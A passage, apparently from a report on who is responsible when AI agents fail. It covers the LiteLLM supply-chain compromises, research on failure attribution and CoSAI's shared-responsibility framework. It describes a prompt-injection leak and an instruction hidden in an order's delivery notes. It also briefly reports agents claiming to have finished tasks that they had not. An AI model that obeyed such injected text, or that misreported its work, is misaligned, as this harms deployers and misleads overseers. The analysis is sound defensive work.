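In August, a much larger estimate of the damage began to circulate. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, said it had identified more than 2,500 "potentially impacted" organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), the company had obtained from confidential sources about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. NopalCyber (2026) describes the same number as pipeline runs, and links them to the whole campaign against LiteLLM and the scanners Trivy and Checkmarx KICS. One pipeline can run many times a day, so probably far fewer than 434,000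 pipelines were affected.

CloudSEK itself warned that the figures "describe reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised, as CPO Magazine reports. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) included the warning in its text but not in its headline. The machine-written summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* left it out and stated both numbers as fact. The warning also matters for responsibility, because some of those organisations may have lost credentials directly through Trivy and never installed a malicious LiteLLM.

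PyPI's download count doesn't show how many victims there were either, and the eventual losses may be impossible to trace. NopalCyber cites an FBI warning from July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the theft. A business that lost money in the autumn would have to show that the key the thief used came from this attack and not from another leak.

### Who lost credentials and who escaped

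The March attack didn't affect deployers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs. LiteLLM had fixed the version of each dependency in that image, and the image didn't rely on the malicious PyPI packages. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also unaffected, as were people who installed the library from its GitHub source or stayed on version 1.82.6.

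The attack reached people who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, either directly or while building their own container image. It also reached people whose agent framework or MCP server automatically pulled in the newest LiteLLM.

Chance played a large part in who lost their keys. Suppose two bookshops used the same framework without fixing versions, and one rebuilt its server on Monday while the other did so at noon on Tuesday 24 March. Only the second would have lost its keys, though both were equally careless. LiteLLM was also inconsistent, since it fixed the versions in its container image but not the version of the scanner that ran in the same environment as its publishing token.

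### What each link could have done

Aqua Security may have had an early chance to stop the attack. LM Market Cap, which is not a strong source, dates the first break-in at Trivy to 28 February, almost three weeks before the malicious release. Open Source For You quotes CloudSEK describing the attack chain as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep". If the token was Aqua's and Aqua knew it had been stolen, replacing it promptly would have protected everyone downstream.

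Of the parties involved, LiteLLM could most easily have guarded against this attack. Pinning Trivy to a specific version takes about one line of configuration, and would have protected LiteLLM's users as long as that version was clean. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* identifies the core problem as pipelines that ran Trivy without checking its integrity. A more lasting repair was to stop storing a publishing token. PyPI offers "Trusted Publishers", which gives an approved build service a short-lived token for each release. CircleCI isn't on PyPI's list of supported services, so LiteLLM had to move its publishing step to GitHub to use it.

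PyPI was in much the same position as Railway with PocketOS, because it received an upload with a valid token and had no obvious reason to refuse it. It quarantined the files 72 minutes after the first report. Faster handling would have helped, but programmers add 700 to 800 new projects to the index every day, and PyPI depends on outside researchers to find the malicious ones. Three days later the same group compromised Telnyx, a library for telephone services. PyPI quarantined those files automatically, but they were available for three hours and 42 minutes, longer than the malicious LiteLLM files had been.

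The makers of agent frameworks could have limited which versions of LiteLLM their products accept. But if every framework required one exact version, two that required different versions couldn't run in the same program. It makes more sense for whoever assembles the finished application to pin the exact versions, and for framework makers to disclose their products' dependencies.

For the bookshop, that means keeping a lock file, a list of the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency, including the indirect ones. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions. It takes a line or two to set up and protects against similar attacks on the shop's other libraries, so it may protect the shop more than any single supplier's precaution.

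A cooldown has two drawbacks. First, it delays security fixes. Attackers exploited the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, so a company that always waits three days to update would still be vulnerable when attacks began. PyPI's answer is to let security fixes skip the delay, but that works only if they are labelled correctly. Second, a cooldown relies on someone else to find the malware. In March, a user raised the alarm after their machine crashed. If all users waited, PyPI would depend entirely on researchers who scan new releases.

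All these omissions pass the but-for test, but the thieves acted last and deliberately. Under the rule about later intervention, that would help Aqua and LiteLLM if a deployer sued them. The deployer could reply that companies protect publishing tokens to stop thieves from using them, so theft is not a remote consequence of failing to protect one.

### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported it independently the same day, and Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported it two days later.

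This time the failure began inside LiteLLM. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, that on 27 May somebody accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents needed the token only to propose changes to code, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's powers. PocketOS had made a similar mistake with its Railway token.

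With that token, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, but that might have attracted attention.

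LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about an hour and 40 minutes and removed the container images about an hour later. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

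The official container image had been safe in March. This time, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images. LiteLLM says that enterprise customers on its private release were unaffected. The victims were therefore mostly users of the free version, who are less likely to have a contract that would let them claim compensation.

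### Which duties an outsider can check

Four kinds of record help show whether a party did its part. A version pin specifies the exact version to install. A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed statement of which pipeline built a file and from what source.

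| Record | Duty it makes checkable | In March | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | The deployer's duty to control what it installs, and LiteLLM's duty to do so with Trivy | Protected deployers who had pinned an earlier version | The same, but a label such as "latest" gave no protection |
| Checksums | The package index's duty to deliver the file that the deployer approved | Blocked a substituted file, but a new version passed with its own valid checksum | The same |
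| Bill of materials | The framework maker's duty to disclose components, and the deployer's duty to act on warnings | Could show quickly whether an agent contained LiteLLM | The same |
| Signed provenance | The library maker's duty to control its releases | Could have exposed the direct upload, had LiteLLM already been using it | The official pipeline had signed the malicious version |

Pinning a dependency to a label doesn't protect developers if someone can point that label at different code. The attackers moved Trivy's version labels in March, and LiteLLM's container labels pointed to malicious images in October. PyPI therefore advises developers to identify code in their pipelines by a fingerprint of its contents, which nobody can redirect.

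Checksums have a different weakness. Xcitium's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breach* notes that the March versions passed the installer's integrity checks because the thieves had published them with valid credentials. The checks confirmed only that the deployer's file matched the one on PyPI, which was itself malicious. A deployer who had recorded the checksum of 1.82.6 was safe because the installer would have rejected any other file.

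After the March attack, Mozilla.ai wrote that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which was true of a stolen PyPI token. LiteLLM then adopted trusted publishing, but in October the attacker took over the GitHub accounts that controlled the pipeline. A deployer can use provenance to verify that a release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but also needs to know who could change that pipeline and who approved the change. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with a method that needs no stored key. This removes another secret that could be stolen, but would not by itself stop someone who controls the pipeline.

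A bill of materials would have shown the bookshop that its agent contained LiteLLM, but it would probably not have listed Trivy, because the LiteLLM project used the scanner while preparing a release and didn't ship it with the library. The shop might not have known that LiteLLM was one of its suppliers. Even if it had, it would have needed a record of the tools in LiteLLM's pipeline to learn about that risk in advance.

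## Experiments that trace a failure to its source

LiteLLM's staff could follow the March attack back to Trivy because a stolen token and a malicious upload both leave traces. When an agent makes a bad decision, the main evidence is a long text log, and somebody has to judge where the work went wrong. Finding the component and step that caused a failure is called failure attribution, and since 2025 researchers have measured how often people and models get it right. Other experiments replace one part of an agent at a time to see how much the results change.

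### The Who&When benchmark

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns working on one task. The tasks were practical questions, many requiring web research. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files.

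Three experts read the logs and named one agent and one step for each failure. They looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if a run contained several. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. The experts applied it by judgement, sometimes visiting the same websites as the agent to see whether the answer had been there. They needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, and the group discussed those until everyone agreed.

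The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read a whole log at once, and found the exact step in 14.2 per cent when it read one step at a time. These figures are averages for two different methods, although Zhang and colleagues credit both to "the best method" in their summary, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this. With the whole log, GPT-4o found the exact step in fewer than 9 per cent of cases, which is worse than random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

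The methods were more useful across many failures than on any single one. All three methods Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. The system's makers could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but a customer seeking compensation for one lost database could not rely on it.

### How far the scores have risen

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on logs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52 per cent of the short logs, which average nine steps. On the long logs, which average 29, Claude Opus 4.8 did best at finding the exact step, at 39 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a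 sample of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 probably found the exact step in just one more long log than Opus 5.

Zheng and colleagues also studied the activations of seven small open models, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads. They trained a simple classifier to identify the failing step from these activations. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step in 48 per cent of short logs, while no prompting method exceeded 14 per cent. They conclude that models contain information about the failure that doesn't reach their answers. That is plausible, but only the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so some of the gain may come from learning where these experts tended to place the blame.

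Much higher scores have been reported for failures that researchers created deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 such failures. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be too easy to spot. A classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time picked out the planted error in all 311 runs of one system. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified it in 59 per cent. In that system, the logged reasoning happened to stop right after the error. Xu and Gao trained models on the labels, and these models learned to rely on the gap. They scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled the gap with ordinary reasoning.

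In another collection, which mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. A company that relies on an attribution tool in a dispute should therefore have to show how well the tool works on natural failures.

### Sorting failures by kind

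Investigators can also classify a failure by kind rather than by where it began. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design or instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Three people who independently labelled 15 logs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The whole dataset covers 1,600 runs, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

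The kind of failure doesn't identify the company responsible, though. One of the 14 kinds is repeating a completed step. The bookshop's agent might pay a refund twice because the model failed to account for the first refund, or because the orchestration layer had dropped it from the prompt.

MAST also draws on systems whose agents share one orchestrator and one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that work for different people and keep private records, and finds kinds of failure that MAST does not include. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

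### Changing one part at a time

In a swap experiment, researchers rerun the same tasks after changing only the model or only the orchestration layer (which they usually call the "scaffold" or "harness"), then compare the scores. This avoids the need to interpret logs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gather comparisons from published results, mostly on programming tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a new swap experiment on customer-service tasks for a shop, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports one on programming tasks.

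| Kept the same | Changed | Effect on tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | From 49.0% to 73.2% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless | From 23.2% to 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own software | 14 to 16 points higher | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
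| Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL's software or Claude Code | 9.5 points apart | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| GPT-4o | One setting that selects the scaffold | Up to 26.7 points apart | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| Kimi K3 | Pi or OpenCode | 1.7 points apart | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
| Inkling | Pi or either of two rivals | 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with Pi | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |

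The 26.7-point gap is the least certain, because it amounts to four tasks out of 15, and repeating a run could change the result by about two tasks. The weakness of the comparisons from published results is that two runs with the same model may also differ in software version or the number of attempts at each task.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tried to separate the effects of the model and the orchestration layer statistically, using 166 public runs on a set of 500 programming problems. The model accounted for 53 per cent of the differences in ability between agents, the orchestration layer for 38 per cent, and particular pairings of the two for 9 per cent. But 93 of the 111 models had run with only one orchestration layer, which made the two effects hard to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and orchestration layers overlapped properly, the shares were 81, 14 and 5 per cent,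 though the orchestration layer's true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 39 per cent. A second benchmark, with repeated attempts at each task, gave 88, 8 and 4 per cent.

The pairing of a model with particular software can have a small effect on average but a large one in particular cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53 per cent, with software from the company EPAM. GPT-4o got one of its worst with the same software, 26 per cent, although it reached 38 or 39 per cent with other software. Neither the model nor the software was defective on its own, so whoever chose to combine them is the natural person to ask about such a failure.

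The results in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggest that the choice of orchestration layer now matters less for some models. It explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. It had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (pieces of text) per solved task with one orchestration layer as with another. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the orchestration layer can change which tasks an agent solves even when the total number solved barely changes, so a customer's failed task might have succeeded with a different one.

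These shares measure how much the products on the market differ from one another, so they shouldn't be read as shares of blame. If every orchestration layer deleted data without confirmation, the differences between them would explain none of the deletions, even though adding a confirmation step to any one layer might prevent most of its deletions. The benchmarks also count unsolved problems, which are a different kind of failure from a deleted database.

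### Operators who investigated their own systems

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to "infrastructure bugs alone", meaning faults in the systems that run its models. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip) and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

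A customer who asked for Sonnet 4 could not see which servers had handled the request. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that the routing was "sticky", so a session that began on the wrong servers tended to stay there. One of the bookshop's employees might have had poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and linked to a full explanation on 17 September. Before then, a deployer could easily have mistaken the fault for a problem with its own prompts.

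An investigator who compared Sonnet 4's scores before and during the decline would have blamed the model. Because Anthropic both trained and ran the model, the investigator would have identified the right company but the wrong repair. If a separate cloud company had been running it, the investigator could have blamed the wrong company too.

A decline in the quality of Claude's coding in spring 2026 came from the orchestration layer, Anthropic's product Claude Code. *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, in The Decoder, dates the first change to 4 March, when the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Anthropic reversed this change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to Willison (2026), who quotes Anthropic's account,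 a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse in combination with other changes to the prompt. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, and PocketOS presumably was too, since it used Cursor. A Claude Code customer could therefore have run the same tasks through the API with other software and perhaps noticed the difference, but few would have had a reason to try. Anthropic's own tests missed all three problems. InfoQ (2026) explains that staff were using different versions of the product, that the clearing bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality.

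Small drops in an agent's success rate are hard to detect. If the rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent, a tester who compares separate samples of tasks from before and after the drop would need about 2,900 tasks in each sample to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing.

Stella Laurenzo, a user with unusually good records, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. She could show from these files that the behaviour had changed, but Anthropic had to explain why. On 23 April the company reset usage limits for all subscribers, a modest form of compensation that required no proof of loss.

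Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) went further in confirming causes in *Agent Mesh*, a study of 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write and repair software. For most of the incidents, they applied the but-for test experimentally by removing the fix and checking that the failure came back. They also report several diagnoses that later measurements disproved.

In 12 incidents, the platform's own checks rejected correct work. The agents could never have satisfied these checks, and one used 107 turns without a single accepted change. Wrong attribution also caused damage when a failure began in two components but the platform ordered repairs to five, and agents broke working code in the three unrelated ones.

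The team built the platform it studied and chose which incidents to record, so the counts may not apply elsewhere. Its method also required it to control almost everything except the model. When four companies each control one part of an agent, none of them can remove a fix from another's product to see what happens.

### Three ways attribution fails

The most common obstacle is an incomplete record. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that developers cannot reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from these logs. They therefore collected 220 failures with full records. Given those records, a model identified the exact step that caused the failure in 30 per cent of cases. This fell to 17 per cent without the prompts and system settings,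 and rose to 33 per cent when the model could also rerun parts of the work.

Organising the record better also helps. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the investigating model identified the exact step that caused the failure 46 per cent of the time when it read the raw log, and 55 per cent when it could follow a map of which steps had influenced which.

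Even a complete log of the agent's words can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Some causes also lie outside the run. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a company's policy lets invoices of up to $25,000 skip a purchasing review, but the agent's instruction file sets the limit at $50,000, so the agent lets a $45,000 invoice skip the review. The log shows the agent making the wrong decision, but the mistake is in the deployer's file. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of its initial 100 failed runs from its dataset because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

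Investigators with a full record may still disagree about which step was decisive. Suppose one of the bookshop's agents selects the wrong orders for deletion, and a second agent, assigned to check the list, approves it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent because they choose the earliest error. Chen and colleagues would blame the second because the failure was still avoidable until the check went wrong. If different companies supplied the two agents, the choice of rule would decide which company was responsible for the loss. The earliest-error rule makes sense for preventing mistakes, while the missed-check rule suits a system designed to catch mistakes after they occur. Neither rule is more accurate, so the parties would have to agree on one.

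Sometimes a failure has no single decisive step. In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by just one. One reason is that a task can have several good solutions. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first might fault them for starting with code, while another expert might consider that fine.

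In and colleagues argue that models scored badly on earlier benchmarks largely because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they compared how models and experts ranked suspicious steps, most models did far better than chance. Their criticism is fair, but a ranked list of suspicious steps doesn't settle who is responsible. A failure may also require two faults at once, in which case experts who name different steps can both be right.

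### Dividing a failure between two causes

Suppose the bookshop tests its deletion agent with two models and two sets of permissions, and measures how often it deletes something it shouldn't.

| | Strict permissions | Loose permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 0% | 2% |
| Careless model | 1% | 9% |

The careless model alone adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate, and the loose permissions alone add 2. Together they add 9, so 6 of those points come only from the combination.

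One way to divide the 9 points is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It introduces the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

- If the careless model comes first, it adds 1 point, and the loose permissions then add 8.
- If the loose permissions come first, they add 2 points, and the careless model then adds 7.

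The model's share is (1 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4 points, and the permissions' share is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. In effect, the method splits the 6 combined points equally.

These shares are poor predictors of how many failures a repair would prevent. Replacing the model would reduce the failure rate from 9 to 2 per cent, preventing 78 per cent of the failures, although the model's share is only 44 per cent. Tightening the permissions would prevent 89 per cent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either repair would prevent the combined failures.

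The shares don't describe individual failures either. With both faults present, 1,000 tasks would produce about 90 failures. If neither fault ever prevents a failure, between 60 and 70 of those 90 needed both faults. In each of those cases, both the model and the permissions are but-for causes, and no experiment could show that the model was 44 per cent responsible.

The equal split is also a convention, because other divisions fit the same measurements. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a "harness share" of the variation in test scores that includes the whole interaction between model and software, though it also reports the interaction separately. If the bookshop likewise assigned all 6 combined points to the permissions, the model would be responsible for 1 point and the permissions for 8. Assigning them all to the model would give the model 7 points and the permissions 2.

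Each party's share also depends on how many parties contribute. Suppose the permissions are loose only if the host offers a broad token and the shop accepts it. With three contributors instead of two, the Shapley method assigns 3 points each to the model, the host and the shop. The model provider's share falls from 4 points to 3, although its model is no safer. As with the but-for test, the shares also depend on which model would replace the careless one.

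A Shapley split can be a defensible way to share a loss between companies that have agreed to use it. It distributes the whole loss, assigning equal shares to equal contributions and nothing to a fault that never makes a difference. It could also be a reasonable starting point for a settlement when each side's fault was serious and neither can show that the other's mattered more. But it can't show that anyone was careless or identify who could make the repair most cheaply.

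### The records an investigator needs

Chen and colleagues' records include each agent's prompts and outputs, its tool calls and the design of the system. These records are enough to study an agent in a laboratory, but the incidents at PocketOS, Amazon and Anthropic also depended on permissions, approvals and changes to the software.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
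| The full prompt at every step, including memory and instruction files | Maker of the orchestration layer, or deployer | Whether the model received correct and complete instructions |
| The model's output, with each tool call and its arguments | Maker of the orchestration layer, or deployer | What the model chose to do |
| The exact model, its settings and the servers that handled each request | Model provider | Whether a fault in running the model affected the answer |
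| The version of the software, its defaults and the date of every change | Maker of the orchestration layer | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Each request for approval, as the user saw it, and the reply | Maker of the orchestration layer, or deployer | Whether a person knowingly accepted the action |
| The token, its permissions and the options available when someone created it | Host and deployer | Whether access was too broad, and who chose it |
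| The command the host received, and the data before and after | Host | Whether the agent's report matches what happened |
| A working copy of the system for repeated reruns | Deployer, with its suppliers' help | Whether removing a suspected cause prevents the failure |

The records are much more useful if every company attaches the same identifier to a request, because an investigator can then match a line in the host's log to the prompt that led to it. Investigators have to repeat each rerun because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single success after a change proves little.

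A store of complete records is a target for thieves, because prompts can contain customers' addresses and tool logs can contain access keys. The bookshop could remove keys before saving a log and delete most records after a few months, as long as it keeps those from any run that went wrong.

The shop can keep its own prompts, approvals and tool results from the first day. It can't record which server answered a request, or which default a supplier changed, unless the supplier tells it. Without a contractual right to those records, it would later have to depend on the supplier's goodwill or a court order.

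## An industry proposal: one accountable party for each component

The bookshop would have less to reconstruct after a failure if it and its suppliers had agreed beforehand who was answerable for each part of the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) proposes a way to reach such an agreement. The coalition, known as CoSAI, is an industry project within the standards organisation OASIS Open, and its governing board approved the framework on 26 May. The listed contributors include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). Suppliers therefore wrote much of the framework, but it still makes model providers accountable for how easily prompt injection can manipulate their models. LangChain accepts less responsibility than this for its own libraries.

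CoSAI's central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, takes this to mean that "shared" is never a valid final answer. The rule is meant to prevent disputes like the one over MCP.

### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles that companies or people can play in them.

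| Layer | What it covers | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Laws, company policies and the people who use the system | AI system users; AI system governance |
| Information | Data, including what an agent may read and remember | Data provider |
| Application | The product built around the model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider |
| Platform | The services that run models and agents | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider |
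| Model provider | The model, its training data and its documentation | Model provider |

The agentic platform and framework provider, or agentic provider for short, makes the orchestration layer. A deployer such as the bookshop supplies the users and the governance. A deployer that builds its own agent is also the application developer.

CoSAI borrows a distinction from management charts between the responsible party, which does the work, and the accountable party, which answers for whether it gets done. For identity and access management, for example, the platform provider is responsible and the organisation using the agent is accountable.

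In the tables that break the layers into components, CoSAI follows its rule and gives each of the 17 rows exactly one accountable party. The agentic provider appears in 12 of those rows, always as "support". Yet CoSAI's description of the roles gives the same provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution. After a harmful tool call, the maker of an orchestration layer could cite the tables in its defence, and its customer could cite the description of the roles.

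A broader table compares ways of buying AI, from a finished product to bare infrastructure, and marks 11 of the customer's 20 entries as "shared". CoSAI defines "shared" as each side having its own complementary obligations, so each component of a shared layer can still have a single owner. The column for rented infrastructure is harder to follow because it gives the customer "full accountability" for every layer but also describes every layer as one that the provider "owns and operates". The appendix is clearer because it lists each side's tasks separately. On the platform layer, for example, the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer looks after everything that runs on them.

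### What Microsoft, Google and AWS publish

CoSAI built on earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's and one that Manral proposed in 2023 for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. CoSAI says those models included only two parties, left regulatory compliance ambiguous, and did not cover training data or the limits on what an agent may do.

The three layers in Microsoft's model are the AI platform, the application and its use. Microsoft and the customer divide the tasks in each layer, and whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model and its plugins. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished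 products because the customer then has less to secure, which is reasonable advice but also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

Microsoft's three-layer model puts the AI model inside the platform layer. This works well when one company supplies both, but it leaves no separate layer for an outside provider whose model runs on someone else's platform. CoSAI's fifth layer covers such providers. Microsoft has since added a separate responsibility model for agents, and its *AI security best practices* refers readers to it.

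Google also publishes a division of duties for its agent platform. Google is responsible for securing the infrastructure and the platform, while customers are responsible for managing access to their data, securing their applications and monitoring them for incidents. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) lists what Google does by default for each security measure and what the customer should consider adding.

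CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no responsibility model specifically for AI. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the company's general division of cloud responsibilities to its agent platform. AWS's AI Security Framework sets out which protections to add and when, but not who is responsible for each. It recommends giving every agent its own identity instead of a copy of a human user's, because the user's permissions are probably too broad for the agent's tasks. In the Kiro case, AWS had reportedly given the agent its operator's permissions.

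All three cloud companies leave the customer in charge of permissions. CoSAI does too, so its framework differs mainly in the responsibilities it assigns to the model provider, the application developer and the maker of the orchestration layer.

### One leak and four owners

CoSAI's main worked example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. Four parties are accountable for different things:

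- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping different customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on input and the controls on access to data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

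CoSAI wants investigators to ask which protections failed and who repairs each one, instead of whose fault the leak was. This is useful because all four contributions might pass the but-for test, and each can still have its own repair.

The duties overlap, though. If the chatbot could read every customer's address, the developer may have built poor access controls, or the organisation may never have said that addresses were off limits. The model provider's duty is also unclear. An investigator could check whether the provider had documented the weakness but would struggle to decide how much weakness was too much. The example omits the agentic provider, although the orchestration layer places the attacker's text in the prompt and runs the query.

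CoSAI complains that work on an incident stalls when nobody owns detection and containment. It makes the deploying organisation accountable for having a plan but doesn't assign those tasks for this leak. Instead, it offers sample prompts for a language model, one of which describes a similar leak and includes the question "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?" Under the accompanying instructions, the model must never leave accountability ambiguous, so a model that follows them will presumably name an owner even where the framework gives no basis for choosing one.

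The appendix adds a table showing who is responsible for each kind of text in the prompt. "Customer" here means the business that buys the service.

| Text in the prompt | Rented infrastructure | Rented AI platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request or data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
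| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Suppose the bookshop builds its agent on a rented platform, and an attacker hides an instruction in an order's delivery notes. When the agent looks up the order, the notes enter the prompt as a retrieved document. Retrieved documents are the only entry marked "shared" in CoSAI's table of responsibilities for prompt injection. CoSAI doesn't explain how to divide that responsibility, so an attack through stored data has no single owner.

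Two other entries seem to assign accountability to a party without control. On a rented platform, the agentic provider is accountable for tool-calling prompts, even though the shop may have written the misleading description of its own tool. If the shop runs an openly available model on its own servers, the model provider remains accountable for the built-in safety prompts, even though the shop can delete them.

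### How accountability moves as autonomy rises

CoSAI ranks agents from level 0 to level 5 by how independently they work. It adapted the scale from SAE J3016, the car industry's classification of automated driving. As the level rises, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves from the user to the companies that built it.

| Level | What the person does | CoSAI's example | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
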